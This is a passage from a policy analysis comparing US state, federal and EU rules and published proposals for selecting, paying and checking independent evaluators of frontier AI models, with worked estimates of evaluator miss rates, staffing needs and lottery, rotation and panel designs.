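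In other ways the Act is stricter than current practice. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and explain any redactions. The report lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest and their methods. But the developer has no duty to publish until it receives the report, so an auditor it drops before then need not appear in the public record.

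The ban on financial interests may be hard to apply because the Act's definitions don't explain the term. It is unclear, for example, whether the ban would cover Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic built around Claude. Accenture could audit Anthropic if the ban covered only shareholdings, but a broader reading might exclude it.

### California's list and registry

California's governor signed two laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An IVO is a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Applicants must describe their qualifications and proposed tests, and the agency must set out how it would remove an IVO for problems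 such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one may pay it reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency decides who may use the title, and the developer decides whether to hire an IVO and which one.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an IVO had certified the model that caused an injury. The injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle whether the developer took reasonable care. Developers now have less reason to seek a review, but also less reason to shop for a lenient one.

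The second law creates a public registry of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. Registration doesn't mean the state endorses an auditor. Auditors may not take a job if they have any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is wider than the Illinois one. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company on the subject of the audit.

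An earlier draft barred auditors from accepting employment with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids people to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

AB 1405 also stops auditors from evaluating their own work. The rule is sensible, but in a small field it could exclude the only outsider able to judge a developer's tests well. For example, an evaluator that designed a developer's internal tests for deception couldn't audit them. Licensed accounting firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards. This may bring large firms into the market, though few of them have tested a frontier model.

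Neither California law requires an audit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Connecticut, Congress and the European code

Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222 on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations for a pilot programme, which a policy institute will evaluate, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Kalkar and colleagues describe the programme as voluntary and say companies whose systems pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. That gives companies a reason to take part, but also to prefer a lenient verifier. Five organisations would be enough for a lottery if all of them could do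 the same work. If each specialised in a different risk, the pilot would have only one evaluator per risk, and the cap would leave no room for a second.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan congressional bill from July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, and CAISI would develop standards. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would make CAISI the main licensing authority and protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection might attract new evaluators, but it would remove one penalty for careless work.

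Federal licensing would give the administration in power a say over which evaluators are eligible. CAISI stopped publishing its own research in 2026, reportedly on instructions from more senior officials. An administration that disliked harsh findings could refuse licences to the evaluators most likely to produce them, rather than suppress the findings afterwards. A federal law could also displace Illinois's law, because Illinois lets developers comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated as at least equivalent, including on audits.

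The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most direct requirement for outside testing. Developers that sign it agree to choose and appoint qualified independent evaluators to test models that could pose systemic risks. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. It may also go ahead without one if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also means that developers lose little if the shortage continues.

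The table compares the six rules. For Connecticut and the federal bill it relies on Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of American measures.

| Rule | Status | Who decides which evaluators qualify | Who selects one | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Nobody in advance | Developer | Developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, criteria due by 2028 | State agency | Whoever wants a review | Assessed company may pay |
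| California AB 1405 | Law, registration from 2029 | Auditors register with the state | No assignment rule | Audited company may pay |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, voluntary pilot | State department, up to five | No rule listed | No rule listed |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill | Commerce Department | No rule listed | No rule listed |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, for companies that sign | Developer, using the code's criteria | Developer | No common fund |

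The Illinois, California and European rules don't require a lottery, a rotation or a panel, and Kalkar and colleagues list no such requirement for the other two.

### Standards for how a review is run

Some proposals from within the field would regulate the terms of the review but not the choice of evaluator. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. A developer could pick its own evaluator and still meet a standard like this. But minimum terms make it harder for the developer to weaken a strict evaluator's review by limiting the evaluator's time or information, and a system that chose evaluators by lottery would need them too.

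Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from a 2025 work by Conrad Stosz of Transluce and others that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some evaluators come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. The rule would therefore exclude some of the people who know a developer's systems best.

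Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second-lowest, which gives auditors more access to private information, for the most advanced developers. Someone other than the developer would have to set the level. Otherwise, a company that had to accept a strict auditor could still ask for a shallow audit.

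They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. But none of their eight recommended next steps would stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

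### A fund that assigns evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors so that developers don't choose their own. The fund would replace each company's assessor after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run it, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum. Contributions would be voluntary, so a developer unhappy with its assessor could stop paying.

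Kalkar and colleagues published a more detailed plan in November 2026 that would legally require companies to pay fees. One body would decide which evaluators qualify and for what kind of work. An evaluator approved to test AI tutors, for instance, wouldn't automatically be approved to test hacking ability. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and assign the evaluators.

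To get an assignment, an evaluator would submit a plan stating its question, its methods and the access it needed. A committee whose members served fixed terms under conflict-of-interest rules would check each plan for technical quality, expertise, staffing and security, then compare prices only among the plans that passed. If several evaluators qualified, the administrator would choose by rotation or by competition. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't name a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of the work, whatever the findings.

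Choosing evaluators by competition could concentrate the work, because the best plans will often come from the evaluators that have already seen the most models. Rotation would spread the work and the experience, but the administrator would have to pick the next evaluator by lot after the model arrived, so that developers couldn't time their releases to get the evaluator they preferred.

The plan would let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't secure a pass by withholding information. An arbitrator would settle disputes over the evaluator's access.

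Disputes over findings would go to what Kalkar and colleagues call a "skilled IVO panel", one or more evaluators who had no part in the original review. The administrator would choose them and pay them from a protected reserve. Unlike the panels that judge every case together, this one would review only selected cases, so its effect depends on which cases reach it. If developers dispute every objection and the second evaluator's decision is final, a model needs only one favourable review out of two. With the error rates used earlier for panels, that raises the share of dangerous models cleared from 20% to 36%. If the panel also re-examined a random half of the clearances, the share would be 28%.

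The plan does allow for this, because evidence of risk could also trigger a new review, which neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto. How often the administrator used that power would determine whether the panel served as a check on lenient findings or mainly heard appeals from developers.

### Cost, speed, expertise and capture

Funding is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million in 2025. Five such companies would raise $50 million to $250 million. Anthropic alone expects to spend about $200 million a year on embedded evaluation. The supervising institutions would add to the cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate that an earlier version of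 the registry alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Speed is harder to achieve because, as Kalkar and colleagues note, leading developers average about two months between model releases. The process would take that long if evaluators had a week to submit plans, the committee a week to choose, the developer a week to object, the evaluator three weeks to test and the developer two weeks to respond. An administrator could save most of the first three weeks by approving a pool of evaluators and their standard plans in advance, leaving only the draw and the conflict check for when a model arrived.

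If five developers each released six models a year and each model needed tests in four domains, evaluators would have to complete 120 reviews a year. At three weeks per review and 48 working weeks a year, that would take about 8 teams, or 48 people in teams of six. Assigning three teams to every review would take about 23 teams, or 138 people. Assigning two and adding a third only when they disagreed would take about 17 teams. These are large numbers for a field of a few hundred people, many of whom couldn't switch from one domain to another. Lighter reviews for minor updates would reduce the load considerably.

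The shortage of expertise is also an argument against regulating now. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators AB 1405 was "premature" because nobody had objective standards for judging AI auditors. She warned that a registry without such standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the standards and the bodies to certify evaluators don't exist yet, but they would start with what a regulator can already check, such as technical knowledge and record-keeping, and add requirements as methods improve.

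One of their suggestions could help show how often each evaluator is wrong, which nobody knows under any of the designs. Forensic laboratories sometimes mix test cases into an analyst's ordinary work without identifying them. An administrator could similarly give evaluators ten models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous. An evaluator that misses 10% of such models would have a 93% chance of catching at least eight, while one that misses 40% would have a 17% chance. This is far quicker than waiting for a record from real releases, though planted dangers may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The administrator would also need to include safe models, because otherwise an evaluator could pass by objecting to every model.

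The administrator could become a new point of concentration, because an official who assigns every evaluator has more influence over the results than any single evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance, have a public body approve its fees and budget, and publish a yearly audit of its accounts. They would also not routinely show the administrator the findings, so that it couldn't easily reward evaluators for agreeable ones. But the administrator would have to know something about a contested finding to choose suitable reviewers, and it is also supposed to consider the quality of an evaluator's past work.

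The plan puts the fund inside the body that decides which evaluators qualify, though under separate governance. A government that controlled that body could shrink the list of qualified evaluators, as it could under federal licensing, even if the administrator assigned the remaining ones fairly. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a nongovernmental body might be better protected from political changes. A public log like the one suggested for lotteries would at least let outsiders see whether the list was shrinking.

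### Six evaluators and one ticket

Suppose an administrator wants to choose one of six approved evaluators, A to F, by lottery to test a new model for biological risk. Only A and B are competent in biology, and B is excluded because it has a consulting contract with the developer. A is therefore certain to be chosen.

The obvious ways to add tickets make the review worse. Suppose A misses 10% of dangerous models, B would miss 30% of this developer's dangerous models because of its contract, and the other four miss 50% because they lack the expertise.

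| Who is in the draw | Tickets | Dangerous models missed on average |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 10% |
| A and B, despite the conflict | 2 | 20% |
| All five without a conflict | 5 | 42% |
| A, and C with staff borrowed from A | 2 | 10%, mostly the same models |
| A and an equally skilled reserve evaluator | 2 | 10%, partly different models |
| A and a new entrant that still misses 30% | 2 | 20% |

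For this one model, A alone is as good as any other choice, but over time A tests every model the developer releases, so its blind spots never change and the developer learns what to expect. The developer could also give A a small contract before the next draw, which would leave no eligible evaluator. Under a rule like the European code's second exception, the developer might then release its next model without an outside test.

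Sharing staff would add capacity but little independence. If A lent biologists to C, the two could work on different models at once, and Kalkar and colleagues would allow such consortia as long as one organisation took responsibility. But C would be using A's people and methods, so both would tend to miss the same dangers. An index that counts organisations would still fall from 10,000 to 5,000 if A and C split the work equally. Borrowing from B wouldn't help, because B's staff would have the same conflict as B.

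A reserve evaluator, perhaps a government institute or a national laboratory, would be more useful. Disqualifying A would then be pointless for the developer, and the reserve could take half of the draws. Somebody would have to pay it to keep trained staff and secure facilities ready. A foreign institute might also lose access at short notice, as the British one nearly did in 2026.

The administrator could also leave A in place and have someone else re-examine some of its reports. Kalkar and colleagues propose checking randomly chosen reviews, those with the most serious consequences, and those that attract credible complaints. B could check A's reports on other developers, but the reserve evaluator would have to check the reports on this developer. If A wrote six reports a year and each had a one-in-five chance of being checked, there would be a 26% chance that none were checked that year.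 Drawing three of the six at random each year would be better, because every flawed report would have an even chance of being checked.

Of these changes, only grants for new entrants would permanently enlarge the pool, and they would also be the slowest to take effect. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for these grants. A newcomer that joined the draw too early would raise the average miss rate, as the table shows. It could first work alongside A, then prove itself on planted test cases, and enter the draw once it matched A's results.

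A 25% cap requires at least four eligible evaluators, but the pool has to be larger because conflicts are common in a field where the same evaluators work for several developers. If each competent evaluator independently had a 50% chance of a conflict with a given developer, a domain would need 12 of them to have at least a 90% chance that four remained eligible. If the chance of a conflict were 25%, seven would be enough. Reducing conflicts can therefore help a lottery as much as adding evaluators, and a ban on consulting for any developer might be quicker than training five new teams.

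### Comparing the designs for AI

The table sets random re-examination beside the three main designs, because it needs the fewest evaluators.

| Design | Main failure it addresses | Competent evaluators needed, without conflicts | Cost in time | Who sees sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot | Developer picks a lenient evaluator | Four, for odds of 25% each | Little, if the pool has clearance in advance | One team |
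| Rotation | Familiarity and hope of repeat work | Two that alternate, more for longer breaks | Each newcomer has to learn the systems | A new team at each change |
| Panel | One evaluator's honest mistakes | Two, with a third on call | As long as the slowest member takes | Two or three teams at once |
| Random re-examination | Careless or slanted work by a regular evaluator | Two | None before release, if the check comes later | A second team, for some reports |

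Using a panel can conflict with choosing evaluators by lottery or rotation when evaluators are scarce. If a domain has only three competent evaluators, a panel of three would use all of them on every model, leaving no selection to make. A lottery would assign one evaluator to each model and keep the other two free for other developers' models, but each model would get only one opinion. An administrator might reasonably use the full panel for the few models whose release could do irreversible harm and a lottery for the rest.

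Timing also affects the choice. A check after release can't prevent the first harm from a model that one evaluator wrongly cleared. It helps least when the developer has published the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall them. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a later check can still lead to stronger safeguards or a withdrawal.

Safeguard testing, in which evaluators try to defeat a model's protections, is the best area to try a lottery now because it has the most outside evaluators and raises fewer problems of secrecy and clearances. For tests of biology, autonomy and deception, an administrator could begin with random re-examination and a reserve evaluator, then add a lottery once there were enough competent evaluators. A developer could also start before a law is passed by letting an outside body choose which of its evaluator's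 reports a second organisation will check.
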